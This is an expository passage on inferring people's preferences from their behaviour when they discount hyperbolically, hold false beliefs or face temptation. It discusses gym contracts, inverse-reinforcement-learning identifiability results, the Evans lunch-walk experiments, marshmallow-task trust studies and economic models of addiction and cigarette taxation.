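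DellaVigna and Malmendier reject this explanation because of the cancellation delays. They suppose that a member who seldom goes would save $1 a day by leaving, and that cancelling takes effort she values at about $15, varying slightly from day to day. A sophisticated member with b = 0.8 waits about 5 days for a convenient moment, and one with b = 0.5 waits less than 15. A naive member with b = 0.7 waits more than 60 days, as the real members did, because each day she expects to cancel soon. The naive model matches the delays only if the effort varies little from day to day. The comparison also concerns averages, so it doesn't rule out that some members chose the flat fee as a commitment device.

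It is less clear how to help the naive member. When she joined, she preferred a future in which she exercised, so a helper who sides with that preference should get her to the gym. But each time she skips, she prefers to stay at home, and a helper who sides with that preference should get her out of the contract. Her payment is evidence of the first preference and her absences are evidence of the second, but the discount function doesn't determine which one counts as what she wants.

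Overconfidence makes the problem harder because, as DellaVigna and Malmendier note, people who overestimate how efficiently they will get things done would behave just as naive people do, even with no failure of self-control. Suppose a gym member expected each visit to take an hour and it takes two. Given the time a visit really takes, she may be right to skip it, and her only mistakes were signing the contract and putting off the cancellation. A friend who made her go would then make her worse off, but would help a naive member carry out her plan.

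Charness and Gneezy (2009), in *Incentives to Exercise*, paid people to visit a gym a number of times in one month. In two studies, later attendance rose markedly compared with control groups, and the whole increase came from people who hadn't been going regularly. They may have wanted to exercise all along, with the money getting them past the difficult first visits. Another possibility is that regular visits made exercise easier or more pleasant, as Stigler and Becker's opera-goer learned to enjoy opera. In that case, they needn't have wanted to exercise before they were paid.

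### Inferring the goal and then removing the bias

Skalse and Abate prove that an observer generally cannot correct for short-sightedness by assuming a hyperbolic planner, inferring the reward function from behaviour, and helping the person do what someone with that reward function and consistent discounting would do. This holds even if the observer knows the planner exactly and has unlimited data.

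The trouble starts with an ambiguity that is harmless in the ordinary case, where a person discounts exponentially at a known rate. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result that her behaviour then determines her reward function only up to a "state-dependent potential". The observer can add a bonus for entering a state and subtract it when she leaves, increased by just enough to offset her discounting. The bonus and the deduction cancel out for her, so her choices stay the same and the altered reward function fits them equally well. They also cancel out if the observer computes her best policy at the same discount rate.

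A change in rewards that cancels out under one discount function no longer cancels when the observer switches to a different one. In the gym example, the woman halves any reward that is one step away. If she gets an extra 20 for buying the membership, she must therefore lose 40 at the next step, whether she exercises or goes home, for her choices to stay the same. Her new rewards are +19 for buying, −56 for exercising and −40 for going home after joining, while the benefits stay at 30 and never joining stays at 0.

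Seen from the start, buying and exercising is now worth 19 − 28 + 10 = 1, and buying and then going home is worth 19 − 20 = −1, both the same as before. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −56 + 15 = −41 and going home is worth −40, so exercising is still worse by 1. A resolute, naive or sophisticated woman therefore does the same under either reward function, and if she makes Boltzmann errors, she makes each mistake just as often under both.

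Counting every step equally removes the bias. Joining and exercising is then worth −1 − 16 + 30 = 13 under the original rewards, so she should join, but 19 − 56 + 30 = −7 under the new rewards, so she should stay away. The observer therefore can't tell whether to help her join, despite knowing exactly how she discounts and having predicted everything she does.

Skalse and Abate prove two general versions of this. The first applies if the person's discount function and the one the observer wants to use instead differ at some delay that is possible given the number of states. Then, in at least one environment, for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy. The second applies if the two functions differ at the first step of delay, as they do for the woman in the gym. The failure then occurs in nearly every environment, specifically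 any where a person's choices affect her chances of reaching some state before the end.

Neither theorem depends on the person being inconsistent. The obstacle comes from changing the discount function, so an observer who sees someone discount exponentially at 0.5 also faces it when predicting what that person would do at 0.9.

Both theorems require an episodic environment, which ends within a fixed number of steps whatever the person does. Without an ending, hyperbolic weights can add up to infinity (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on grows without limit), so there may be no best policy to compute. The requirement also means that no state can recur, so this week's visit to the gym is formally a different state from last week's and may carry a different reward. Assuming that exercise is equally unpleasant every week would leave an observer with fewer rival reward functions.

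Other outside knowledge can help in the same way. The woman's choices fit perfectly with her getting 19 from signing a form and then losing 40 whatever she does next, so an observer could rule this out only from knowledge of people in general. Those payoffs may seem absurd, but DellaVigna and Malmendier take seriously the idea that membership makes people feel virtuous, and it isn't strange to imagine someone feeling good when she signs up and guilty afterwards.

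Changing the timing would distinguish these two reward functions. Suppose the club makes new members wait one extra step before they can exercise or leave. The repayment of 40 is now two steps away when she joins and counts for only 40/3 ≈ 13.3, so under the new rewards joining and then going home is worth 19 − 13.3 = 5.7. A sophisticated woman with those rewards would join just for the glow, whereas one with the original rewards would still stay away. The change would rule out some candidates, but more than one reward function would still fit her behaviour.

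Even an observer who knew the original rewards were correct would have to decide which discount factor counts as unbiased. Joining and exercising is worth about 1.3 at γ = 0.65, so the woman should join, but about −0.7 at γ = 0.55, so she should stay at home. Both are consistent ways to discount, and her behaviour at the gym can't show which one she ought to have. Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person whose plans conflict over time, provided she takes the conflict into account.

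## Telling false beliefs from temptation

People can also fail to get what they want because they hold false beliefs, like the gym member who misjudges how long a visit takes. To explain such behaviour, an observer has to infer what a person believes as well as what she wants and how she discounts future rewards.

The program that Evans and colleagues tested on restaurant trips can infer a person's preferences, false beliefs and susceptibility to temptation together. It uses the path the person takes to lunch through a grid of streets with two donut stores, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop.

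### Two walks to lunch

Alice sets out on the shortest path to the café, but on the way she stops at a donut store and eats there. If she wanted the café, she should have kept walking, and if she wanted donuts, another donut store was slightly closer to her starting point. Temptation would explain her route. On this account, she preferred the café from a distance and didn't foresee that she would prefer donuts once she was near them.

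Beth takes a longer route that avoids this donut store and eats at the café. She may have the same tastes as Alice but know that she would give in if she went past the store.

Both walks also have explanations that don't involve temptation, and these change what the observer should conclude about each woman's favourite meal.

| Walk | Explanation | What she most wants |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's | She gave in to temptation | The café |
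| Alice's | She didn't know the nearer donut store was open | Donuts |
| Alice's | She likes the further store's donuts better | Donuts from that store |
| Beth's | She kept away from temptation | The café |
| Beth's | She was going to the noodle shop and found it closed | Noodles |

### Adding beliefs to the planner

The program describes a person by five things: the rewards she gets from each restaurant, her beliefs about which restaurants are open, her discount rate k, the noise in her choices, and her type. Her type determines whether she discounts and, if so, whether she is naive or sophisticated. She chooses by the Boltzmann rule, and the value of each action is the sum of the hyperbolically discounted rewards that her beliefs lead her to expect from it. If she is almost sure that the noodle shop is open, walking towards it has nearly the full value of a plate of noodles, even when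 the shop is closed. When she sees something new, such as a locked door, she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. To predict her later choices, the program resets the delay to zero at each step if she is sophisticated, but not if she is naive.

The program starts by treating all values within set limits as equally likely. If it assumes that Alice knows which restaurants are open, it infers from her walk that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than donuts, but not by enough for her to have resisted them.

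If Beth was confident that the closed shop was open, the path she walked is most probable when she likes noodles a great deal. If she didn't think it was open, the path is equally probable however much she likes them.

### What people made of the walks

Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people, split between the two walks, rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. They knew the walker had accurate information, and they had already seen two trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. Alternatives such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk scored lower.

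In the second experiment, people saw no earlier trips and didn't know whether the walker's beliefs were accurate. The two donut stores could differ in quality, and in Beth's case the noodle shop was closed. Thirty-one people wrote explanations of Alice's walk and 40 wrote explanations of Beth's. One person wrote that the walker "did not know there was a closer location". For each walk, the program and the people rated the same three kinds of explanation most plausible, and both rated false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation.

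Evans and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of rewards that temptation requires. Suppose donuts are worth 10 to Alice, the café is worth V, and k = 1. She starts 9 steps from the nearer donut store and 12 steps from the café. After 9 steps towards the café, she is 1 step from the other donut store and 3 steps from the café.

- At the start, she heads for the café if V/13 is more than 10/10, so V must be above 13.
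- At the turning, she goes for the donuts if 10/2 is more than V/4, so V must be below 20.

Beth's walk requires an even narrower range of values for the café. If avoiding the donuts makes her route 14 steps long, the café has to be worth more than 15 for the detour to beat the nearer donut store. If it were worth more than 20, she could trust herself to walk straight past the donuts. Temptation also requires steep enough discounting, since with V = 18, Alice resists the donuts if k is below about 0.67. But if Alice prefers donuts and doesn't know about the nearer store, she can take the same walk with any V below 10 and no discounting.

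An observer who starts with no strong beliefs about V and k should therefore give temptation less weight, because it fits only a small part of their range. This doesn't mean that temptation is rare. An observer who already knows that Alice likes the café and has eaten at both donut stores can rule out most of the alternatives, as participants in the first experiment could.

The third experiment used two donut trips and one café trip. The program gave the café 59%, and 54% of people agreed. The reported margin of error of 7 points may be too small, because if each of the 50 people gave one yes-or-no answer, the usual margin would be about 14 points. Nearly everyone would have chosen donuts if they had simply counted meals, so the result suggests that people did not just count, but it is very weak evidence that they favour the café.

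The café trip in this experiment repeats Beth's walk. Evans and colleagues cite their first two experiments to argue that people read it as a detour around temptation, but participants rated that explanation highest only in the first. If the walker had been looking for noodles, the café might just have been the next place on her path, and the trip would be little evidence of whether she prefers the café to donuts.

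### Human judges as the standard

Evans and colleagues assume that people are good at inferring each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations, so they compare the program with human judges. The agreement shows that the program can reproduce some of the explanations people give and roughly match how plausible people find them. It also shows that people don't treat every departure from the best path as random error, so a method that does will sometimes draw conclusions that most people would reject.

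Matching people's judgements can't show that the program's conclusions are correct, because Alice and Beth are fictional and have no real preferences to check against. If people are too quick to see weak will in others, a program that matches them will make the same mistake. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority for later work.

An experiment can avoid this problem by changing only what someone believes. Researchers can then see how much of the behaviour depended on that belief, without asking anyone to guess.

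### The marshmallow task

Psychologists have done something close to this with the marshmallow task. An adult offers a young child one marshmallow now, or two if the child can wait alone until the adult comes back. In one early study, 75% of children gave in, after an average of 5.72 minutes. Later studies linked longer waits to higher school test scores and less drug use in later life, which encouraged the common view that the task measures self-control.

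Waiting makes sense only if the second marshmallow is likely to come. Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013), in *Rational snacking*, tested whether children take this into account. They randomly assigned 28 children, aged three and a half to nearly six, to an adult who kept her promises or one who broke them.

Each child began with an art project. The adult offered worn crayons in a jar, or new art supplies if the child waited. She had sealed the jar so tightly that every child waited the full two and a half minutes. She then came back with either a tray of new supplies or only an apology. She repeated the procedure with a small sticker and the promise of better ones. Finally, she put a marshmallow on the table, promised a second one for waiting, and left for up to 15 minutes.

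| | Adult who kept her promises | Adult who broke her promises |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 12 min 2 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Children who waited all 15 minutes | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

Because the researchers assigned the children at random, a difference in long-standing self-control is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Popular Science's *New Version of Classic Marshmallow Experiment Upends Original Conclusions* quotes one child's response to the final offer from an adult who had broken her promises: "Are you sure you have other marshmallows? You better have other marshmallows."

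Kidd and colleagues don't claim that self-control is irrelevant. They cite earlier research in which hiding the treats lengthened the average wait by 3.75 minutes. Hiding a marshmallow gives a child no new reason to trust the adult, so the longer wait suggests that temptation matters too. Even the children who held out had to work at it, dancing in their seats and singing to get through the wait, according to the University of Rochester's *Delaying Gratification Depends as Much on Nurture as on Nature*.

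### Distrust and impatience in one choice

A simple calculation shows why the choice can't separate the two causes. Count one marshmallow as 1 and two as 2. A child waits if

2 × (chance that the adult delivers) × (weight given to a delayed treat) > 1.

Suppose one child is 90% sure that the adult will keep her promise but gives a delayed treat a weight of only 0.4. Another is only 40% sure but gives it a weight of 0.9. For both children, waiting is worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.72, so both eat immediately. The next table shows the value of waiting if the adult first proves completely reliable, or if she instead covers the treat, which raises the weight to 0.95 for both children.

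| Child | At first | Adult proves reliable | Adult covers the treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting but impatient | 0.72, eats | 0.80, eats | 1.71, waits |
| Patient but distrustful | 0.72, eats | 1.80, waits | 0.76, eats |

Changing one factor at a time tells the children apart. An observer who only watched them eat could call both impulsive.

Even a child who starts to wait and then gives up may be acting on a changed belief about the wait rather than giving in to temptation. According to Medical Xpress (2013), most children give up partway, and the adult in the classic task says only that she will be gone for "a few minutes" or "a little while". The child therefore has to guess how long the wait will be, and her guess can change as time passes. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the adult will be back in 2 minutes and a 20% chance that it will take 20. She expects to wait 5.6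 minutes on average. After 3 minutes alone, she knows it will be the longer wait, with 17 minutes still to go. If a second marshmallow is worth 10 minutes of waiting to her, it makes sense for her to start waiting and then stop, without any change in her preferences or weakness of will.

Distrust can look like impatience when adults make choices about money. In *Delaying gratification depends on social trust* (2013), Michaelson, de la Vega and colleagues had each of 138 adults read about a trustworthy, untrustworthy or neutral character, assigned at random. The adults then chose between an imaginary $5 now from that character and $11 to $34 after 4 to 150 days. The researchers fitted a hyperbolic discount function to the answers, and the fitted discount rate, k, was higher for people who had read about the untrustworthy character. An observer who used the same function and ignored beliefs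 would conclude that these people cared less about the future, when they probably just doubted that the money would arrive.

### Doubts about the marshmallow result

Michaelson and colleagues also question whether Kidd and colleagues changed only the children's trust. The adult who broke her promises also left the children without the better crayons and stickers. Disappointment might have weakened their self-control, so that they ate sooner without judging the promise. Kidd and colleagues found no systematic difference between the groups in smiling, fidgeting or apparent contentment at the start of the wait. That makes a difference in mood less likely, but it doesn't measure how much willpower the children had left. The study of adults avoids the problem because nobody received or lost anything, though imaginary money is very different from a marshmallow within reach.

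*Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* (Pesch and Koenig, 2018) repeated the art project with 75 three- and four-year-olds and found a smaller gap. When the adult had kept her promises, 72% of the children waited the full 15 minutes, compared with 40% when she had come back with nothing. In a third group, the adult said she was saving the best supplies for herself, then returned with another set the child could use. Only 28% of these children waited the full time.

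The third group makes it less likely that missing out on new supplies explains the whole effect. It also complicates the idea that the children were estimating the adult's reliability. Pesch and Koenig think the children in this group were reacting to a personal breach of trust, because they were still as willing as the other groups to believe the adult about where objects were hidden. But an adult who says she keeps the best things for herself also gives a child some reason to doubt that more marshmallows are coming, so the experiment doesn't separate resentment from a sensible prediction.

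University of Michigan researchers repeated the experiment again in 2020 with 60 children at their schools, according to the online publication Silicon Canals. Children again waited longer for the reliable adult, but the effect was smaller than in the original study and differed between boys and girls. The direction of the original result therefore looks fairly secure, though its size was probably due in part to that study's small sample.

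Waiting is ambiguous too. In *Who is running our experiments?*, St. Pierre, White and Johnson (2023) tested 159 children in the Toronto area, and only 22% waited the full 15 minutes. The White children were more likely to wait for a Chinese or Chinese-Canadian adult than for a White one. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought children might trust an adult of another race less. They suggest that these children felt less at ease and therefore less free to eat the treat, though the study used only four adults. If they are right, a child can wait a long time out of nervousness, without strong self-control or firm trust in the adult.

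These doubts also affect what we can infer about a child's future from a short wait. *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, published in 2018, focused on children whose mothers hadn't completed college. Each extra minute of waiting at age four predicted about a tenth of a standard deviation more achievement at 15. This link was half the size found in the original studies, and it shrank by two-thirds once the researchers adjusted for other differences between the children. Kidd and colleagues suggest that growing up among unreliable people might contribute both to short waits and to later difficulties. If so, teaching a child to resist sweets would leave much of the problem unsolved.

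### Information, a commitment device or nothing

In slides for a talk on their paper, Evans and colleagues suggest that the method could help people overcome their biases. That would be useful for Alice only if temptation explains her behaviour. A helper could either tell her that the nearer donut store is open or offer her a commitment device, such as a prepaid lunch at the café.

| Why Alice ends up at the further donut store | If the helper tells her about the nearer store | If she pays for the café in advance |
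|---|---|---|
| She gives in to temptation | She already knew, so it doesn't help | She eats where she planned to |
| She doesn't know the nearer store is open | She gets her donuts with a shorter walk | She gets a meal she likes less |
| She prefers the further store's donuts | It makes no difference | She gets a meal she likes less |

In the last case, the helper should do nothing. If the helper doesn't know which case applies, starting with the information makes sense, because it hardly inconveniences Alice and the helper can tell from her next walk whether she lacked it. Offering the prepaid lunch is also fairly safe if she can refuse it, but a naive Alice may refuse because she doesn't expect to be tempted.

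Covering the marshmallow or moving it out of reach works as a commitment device for a child who trusts the adult but can't resist the treat. A child who doubts the adult needs evidence that the adult keeps promises, and taking away the one treat the child is sure of would confirm those doubts.

Her doubts may be reasonable but wrong. In Kidd and colleagues' experiment, every child received three more marshmallows at the end, whether or not they had waited. A child who knew this would still have had no reason to leave the first one uneaten.

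A child who doubts that a promised treat will come is sometimes right. Kidd and colleagues imagine a four-year-old in a crowded shelter, used to theft and broken promises, for whom "the only guaranteed treats are the ones you have already swallowed". If nobody is going to bring her a second marshmallow, eating the first at once is her best choice. Reassuring her that the second will come would give her a false belief, and teaching her to be patient would make her lose the treat.

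## Addiction as a choice, a self-control problem or a malfunction

A smoker who reads the warning on every packet and lights up anyway probably knows what cigarettes do. She may be giving in to temptation, or she may think smoking is worth it. Each cigarette also changes how much she will want the next one.

Economists have modelled addiction in four main ways. The models predict much of the same behaviour for a smoker, but they differ on what she wants and whether a cigarette tax would help her.

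### Smoking as a consistent plan

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, assume that addicts carry out a consistent plan and foresee where it leads. A smoker's enjoyment in period t, written U(t), depends on how much she smokes, on what else she consumes, and on a stock S that her past smoking has built up. If a is the amount she smokes and f is the share of the stock that fades each period, a simple version of the stock is

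S next period = (1 − f)(S + a).

A larger stock lowers her well-being, for example by damaging her lungs, but it also makes another cigarette worth more to her. She chooses how much to smoke so as to maximise

U(t) + γU(t+1) + γ²U(t+2) + …

where γ is an ordinary, constant discount factor. Each cigarette therefore has what Becker and Murphy call a full price, which is the shop's price plus the value of the later harm. If she smokes, the cigarette is worth at least that much to her.

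Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more later. This happens when past use raises the value of another dose by more than it raises the full price. The definition covers jogging and religion as well as heroin.

The model can explain some behaviour that looks irrational. When the feedback is strong, the stock has a threshold. Smoking dwindles to nothing below it and climbs to a high, steady level above it, so few people smoke a little for years. A period of stress can push someone over the threshold and leave them addicted after the stress has passed. People end strong addictions abruptly, because every cigarette they give up makes the next one less attractive.

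On this account, the smoker wants to smoke, given her history and the price. Critics object that real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because a divorce or a death has made them unhappy, and that they would be "even more unhappy" without the drug. If they are right, a helper who hid a grieving widow's cigarettes would make her unhappier.

Gul and Pesendorfer point out in *Harmful Addiction* (2005) that an observer can't tell a harmful addiction from a beneficial one in this model. Smoking counts as harmful because its pleasant effects come first and its unpleasant effects later, and jogging counts as beneficial because the order is reversed. But choices depend only on the discounted total, so they don't reveal when each kind of effect arrives.

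### The same cigarette with present bias

Gruber and Kőszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, keep Becker and Murphy's stock and change the discounting. Their smoker maximises

U(t) + b(γU(t+1) + γ²U(t+2) + …)

where b, below 1, is the factor for present bias. They take her real interest to be the plan she would make for her future, in which she smokes less than she ends up smoking.

Suppose a cigarette gives a benefit of 10 now and causes a harm of 14 next period. A consistent smoker with γ = 0.7 counts the harm as 9.8, so smoking is worth 0.2 to her. A smoker with b = 0.6 and no other discounting counts the harm as 8.4, so she smokes too.

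The day before, the consistent smoker weights the pleasure by 0.7 and the harm by 0.49, so she still expects a net gain of 7 − 6.86 = 0.14. The present-biased smoker weights both the pleasure of 10 and the harm of 14 by 0.6, so she expects a net loss of 0.6 × (14 − 10) = 2.4. She would pay up to that amount that day for someone to keep cigarettes away from her, while the consistent smoker would pay nothing.

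An observer who only watches the two women smoke can't tell them apart, but might be able to by offering to lock away their cigarettes. This test works only if the present-biased smoker is sophisticated, because a naive one expects to turn the cigarette down anyway.

For this reason, Gruber and Kőszegi distinguish quitting aids, which make it less unpleasant not to smoke, from self-control devices, which make smoking itself less attractive. A consistent smoker might well want a quitting aid but has no use for a self-control device. Yet smokers do use self-control devices when they bet with friends that they will quit, or announce that they are quitting so that failure will embarrass them. In one study, participants tore up a dollar bill for each cigarette above a daily limit.

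Smokers also predict their own behaviour badly. Gruber and Kőszegi cite figures showing that 56% of American high-school seniors who smoked said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who had expected to quit were still smoking, nearly the same as the 72% among those who had expected to continue. Naive present bias would explain this, but so would a consistent smoker's false belief that quitting is easy. Gruber and Kőszegi doubt that adults could be so slow to correct that belief, since the average smoker tries to quit about every eight and a half months and more than half of serious attempts fail within a week.

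### Smokers who react to tomorrow's tax

Becker and Murphy's model predicts that smokers will cut down before a price rise they know is coming. In 1994 Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy tested this on cigarette sales in American states from 1955 to 1985 and found that sales were lower when the next year's price was higher. Someone who ignored the future would not react until the price changed, so economists read the result as support for rational addiction.

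Gruber and Kőszegi found the test weak. Smokers could seldom have known the next year's price, because only 8 of 160 state tax changes between 1973 and 1996 became law at least a year before taking effect. Sales can also differ from smoking, because people can stockpile cigarettes. And if prices rose in states where smoking was already declining, the data would show the same pattern even if smokers had no foresight. When Gruber and Kőszegi used taxes instead of prices and allowed each state its own trend, the effect changed sign.

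They then looked at the weeks or months between a tax increase becoming law and taking effect, and found that sales rose. California passed a 25-cent increase in November 1988. Sales there went from 6.68 packs a person that month to 8.71 in December, then fell to about 6 after the tax began in January.

To measure smoking itself, Gruber and Kőszegi used American birth records from 1989 to 1996, which state how much each mother smoked. After a tax increase became law but before it took effect, mothers smoked less, by about 1.8% for a tax increase that would raise the price by 10%. New mothers are not typical smokers, and the estimate is imprecise, but it is better evidence of foresight than the earlier sales figures.

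However, present-biased smokers also have foresight, so they would react early too. Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker 8 units of utility now and takes away 14 next period, but adds 4 to the pleasure of next period's cigarette if she smokes one. Her net loss next period is 10 if she keeps smoking and 14 if she stops.

| Smoker | She expects to smoke next period | She knows a tax will make her stop next period |
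|---|---|---|
| Ignores the future | 8, smokes now | 8, smokes now |
| Consistent, γ = 0.7 | 8 − 7 = 1, smokes now | 8 − 9.8 = −1.8, stops now |
| Present-biased, b = 0.6 | 8 − 6 = 2, smokes now | 8 − 8.4 = −0.4, stops now |

The announcement makes both forward-looking smokers stop immediately. The present-biased smoker is glad to have stopped because, as she judges it beforehand, she was losing 2 on each cigarette, while the consistent smoker has given up something she wanted.

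In principle, how strongly smokers react to price rises at different times in the future would reveal b. Gruber and Kőszegi tried to compare these reactions, but their estimates were too imprecise, and they acknowledge that they have not proved smokers are inconsistent. They prefer their model mainly because laboratory studies of choice over time repeatedly find inconsistency.

### Temptation that is costly to resist

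Gul and Pesendorfer think that a smoker has one set of preferences throughout, which cover the options in front of him as well as the one he takes. They reject the idea that he is a series of selves with different aims. They imagine a man who throws out his last pack and then accepts a cigarette from a friend. When the friend's wife gets angry, the friend gives an excuse that few people would accept, which is that only the man's self of yesterday wanted to quit, and a different self came to visit today.

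If a is how much of the drug he uses now, a₀ is how much he used last period and c is everything else he consumes, his well-being is

W(a₀) = max[u(c, a) + σ(a₀)v(a) + γW(a)] − max[σ(a₀)v(a)]

where each maximum runs over everything he can afford. The part u + γW is his commitment utility, which is how he would rank the options if he could fix his choice in advance. The part σv is the pull of temptation, and for an addictive drug σ rises with past use. The subtracted term is the pull of the most tempting thing available. If he takes that option, the two pulls cancel, but if he takes anything less tempting, the difference is the cost of his self-control.

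The earlier cigarette also fits this model, with a commitment utility of 10 − 14 = −4 and a pull of 5.6. If he smokes, he gets −4 + 5.6 − 5.6 = −4, and if he resists, he gets 0 − 5.6 = −5.6. So he smokes, which is the right choice while the cigarette is there. If no cigarette were available, he would get 0.

This smoker wants the cigarettes gone, but if they are there, he wants to smoke. His choice at the friend's house shows what he prefers when he is tempted, but only his earlier choices about what to keep within reach show what he would prefer otherwise. Gul and Pesendorfer call his smoking compulsive because it differs from what he would have committed to, and they call a drug addictive if using it makes later use more compulsive.

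Their model also predicts a kind of commitment that present bias doesn't. If the pull were only 3, the man would resist, but resisting would leave him worse off by 3, so he would still pay to have the cigarettes taken out of the house. A present-biased smoker who knew she would resist would pay nothing, since removing them wouldn't change what she did. People who lock away things they would have resisted anyway could therefore help an observer tell the two models apart.

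### Use as a malfunction

In all three models so far, the smoker does the best she can by some standard she holds at the time. *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) drops this assumption. Its premises are that addicts often use drugs by mistake, that experience sensitises them to cues that trigger these mistakes, and that they understand this weakness and try to manage it.

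An earlier version, *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (2002), describes the mechanism. In a "cold" mode, a person considers all her options and their consequences, including the risk of later mistakes. In a "hot" mode, she uses the drug whatever her preferences are. If h(S) is the chance that a cue puts her in the hot mode, and her past use S raises it, the model in simplified form is

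V(S) = (1 − h(S)) × (value of her best choice) + h(S) × (value of using the drug).

The same preferences determine both values. This resembles the shopper who automatically reaches for the usual shelf, except that each slip makes the next more likely. She may use the drug in either mode, but her use is evidence that she wants it only in the cold mode, when she chooses it.

In *From neuroscience to public policy (2005)*, Bernheim and Rangel explain the theory to a general audience and give the biological case for it. A fast, simple system in the brain learns which actions have brought short-term rewards in which surroundings. It works well for ordinary goods, and slower reasoning can overrule it. According to Bernheim and Rangel, addictive drugs also act on this system directly, so it can drive someone towards a drug for reasons other than the pleasure she will get from it. That would help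 explain why many users carry on after the high has faded.

Their behavioural evidence includes addicts describing a relapse as a mistake while it is happening, and people relapsing more often in the places where they used to take drugs. They also cite figures for American smokers in 2000, when about 70% said they wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day to try to quit, but only 4.7% stayed off cigarettes for more than three months.

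In this model, as in the others, smokers can respond to an announced tax. A smoker in the cold mode who knows that future slips will cost more has a reason to cut down now so that she slips less often.

### What a tax would do

The table shows the value to each smoker of a tax of 2 on the cigarette that gives a benefit of 10 and a later harm of 14, ignoring what the government does with the money. For the consistent smoker, it discounts the harm as she does, and for the others it counts the harm in full.

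| Smoker | No tax | Tax of 2 | No cigarettes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Smokes, 0.2 | Abstains, 0 | 0 |
| Present-biased | Smokes, −4 | Abstains, 0 | 0 |
| Tempted, with a pull of 5.6 | Smokes, −4 | Abstains, −5.6 | 0 |
| In the hot mode | Smokes, −4 | Smokes, −6 | 0 |

Three of them quit in response to the tax. This makes one slightly worse off, one much better off and one clearly worse off, but an observer can't tell from their response which is which.

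If smokers are consistent, a tax should cover only the harm they do to other people. Gruber and Kőszegi report that the Congressional Research Service put this harm at about 33 cents a pack, excluding second-hand smoke (19 to 70 cents) and the long-run costs of low birth weight (42 to 72 cents). American cigarette taxes then averaged 65 cents a pack. In *Smoking's 'Internalities'*, Gruber writes that under the traditional model the best tax might have been below its 1995 level.

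Gruber and Kőszegi's own figure is much higher because it includes the harm that smokers do to themselves. They value a year at the end of a smoker's life at $99,110 and assume that smokers die 6.1 years early on average, which comes to $30.45 a pack. A consistent smoker has already taken this harm into account, so the government can ignore it. A present-biased smoker with b = 0.9 from one month to the next, which they consider a modest bias, ignores a tenth of the harm, or about $3.05 a pack.

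The best tax is lower than $3.05, because a sophisticated smoker already holds back today to restrain herself tomorrow. If H is the later harm from a pack and λ measures how much a larger stock raises her current smoking, the tax is

(1 − b)H × [1 − γ(1 − f)(1 + λ)] / [1 − γ(1 − f)(1 + (1 − b)λ)].

With γ = 1, f = 0.6 and λ = 0.7, this gives $3.05 × 0.32/0.572, or about $1.70. Other values of f and λ give figures from $0.33 to $2.89. Gruber and Kőszegi set aside the lowest figure because it implies that smokers would keep adjusting to a new tax for many months, whereas most of the change in their data came early. They conclude that this part of the tax should be at least about a dollar. This part would need to be higher for naive smokers.

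The estimate would be higher if it included illness before death. It judges the smoker's welfare by her long-run preferences, which Gruber and Kőszegi defend by saying that she would use those preferences if she voted today on a tax starting tomorrow. They also show that a small tax makes her better off judged by her preferences at any moment, including while she is smoking, because she loses almost nothing by smoking slightly less today and gains from smoking less in the future. So the case for some tax doesn't depend on using her long-run preferences. Gruber and Kőszegi note that if her welfare were judged by her preferences at the moment the tax begins, the best tax would be lower, though not by much when γ is close to 1 and b is well above 0, as in their calculation.

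Gul and Pesendorfer reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, a tax that only raises the price always makes the user worse off, as it does the tempted smoker in the table. He could have abstained before the tax but judged that it was not worth the effort, and the tax leaves the cigarette just as tempting. A fall in drug use therefore doesn't show that a policy is working. Removing the drug can help him if he would commit in advance to using none, given the chance. A rehabilitation centre that he enters voluntarily can also help.

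This result depends on the tax leaving the temptation as strong as before. If the tax of 2 also cut the pull of the cigarette from 5.6 to 3.6, the tempted smoker would abstain, because abstaining would give him −3.6, slightly better than the −4 he gets from smoking. In *Temptation and Taxation*, Krusell, Kuruşçu and Smith (2010) apply the same kind of preferences to people who are tempted to spend instead of save, and find that the government should subsidise saving because the subsidy makes giving in less attractive.

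Gul and Pesendorfer also cite a poll taken in Connecticut in February 2002, when the state was considering a 61-cent tax increase. Among smokers, 66% opposed the increase and 32% supported it, while 78% of non-smokers supported it. Gruber and Kőszegi's model implies that smokers should vote for such a tax, so the poll seems to count against it. But the model assumes that the government returns the money to smokers, whereas Connecticut planned to use most of it to reduce its deficit. Smokers who wanted help with quitting may have opposed the tax because they didn't want to pay for everyone else.

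Bernheim and Rangel (2002) find cases in which the government should subsidise an addictive drug even though people use too much of it, and in which a ban may still be better than a tax. One possible explanation is that the smoker in the hot mode uses the drug whatever the price. The tax takes 2 from her and prevents nothing, while a subsidy would leave her more money for everything else, much like insurance against an illness. She would stop using the drug only if it were kept out of her reach.

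The last column of the table assumes that the ban works. Bernheim and Rangel observe that banned drugs are still widely used in the United States, that the bans have encouraged organised crime, and that more than 625,000 people were in prison for drug offences in 1999. They see more promise in limits on advertising, which remove cues, and in measures that help people regulate themselves.

The tobacco industry complicates all these figures. *Cigarette Taxes with Endogenous Addictiveness* assumes a monopoly producer, whose high price already discourages smoking. The corrective tax could then be positive, or it could be negative if this effect outweighs present bias and the harm to others.

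### Whether smokers are happier after a tax rise

Another way to choose between the models is to ask smokers how they feel. Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan did this in the early 2000s and, as Gul and Pesendorfer report, found evidence that smokers are happier after cigarette taxes go up. Gruber and Kőszegi's model predicts this result.

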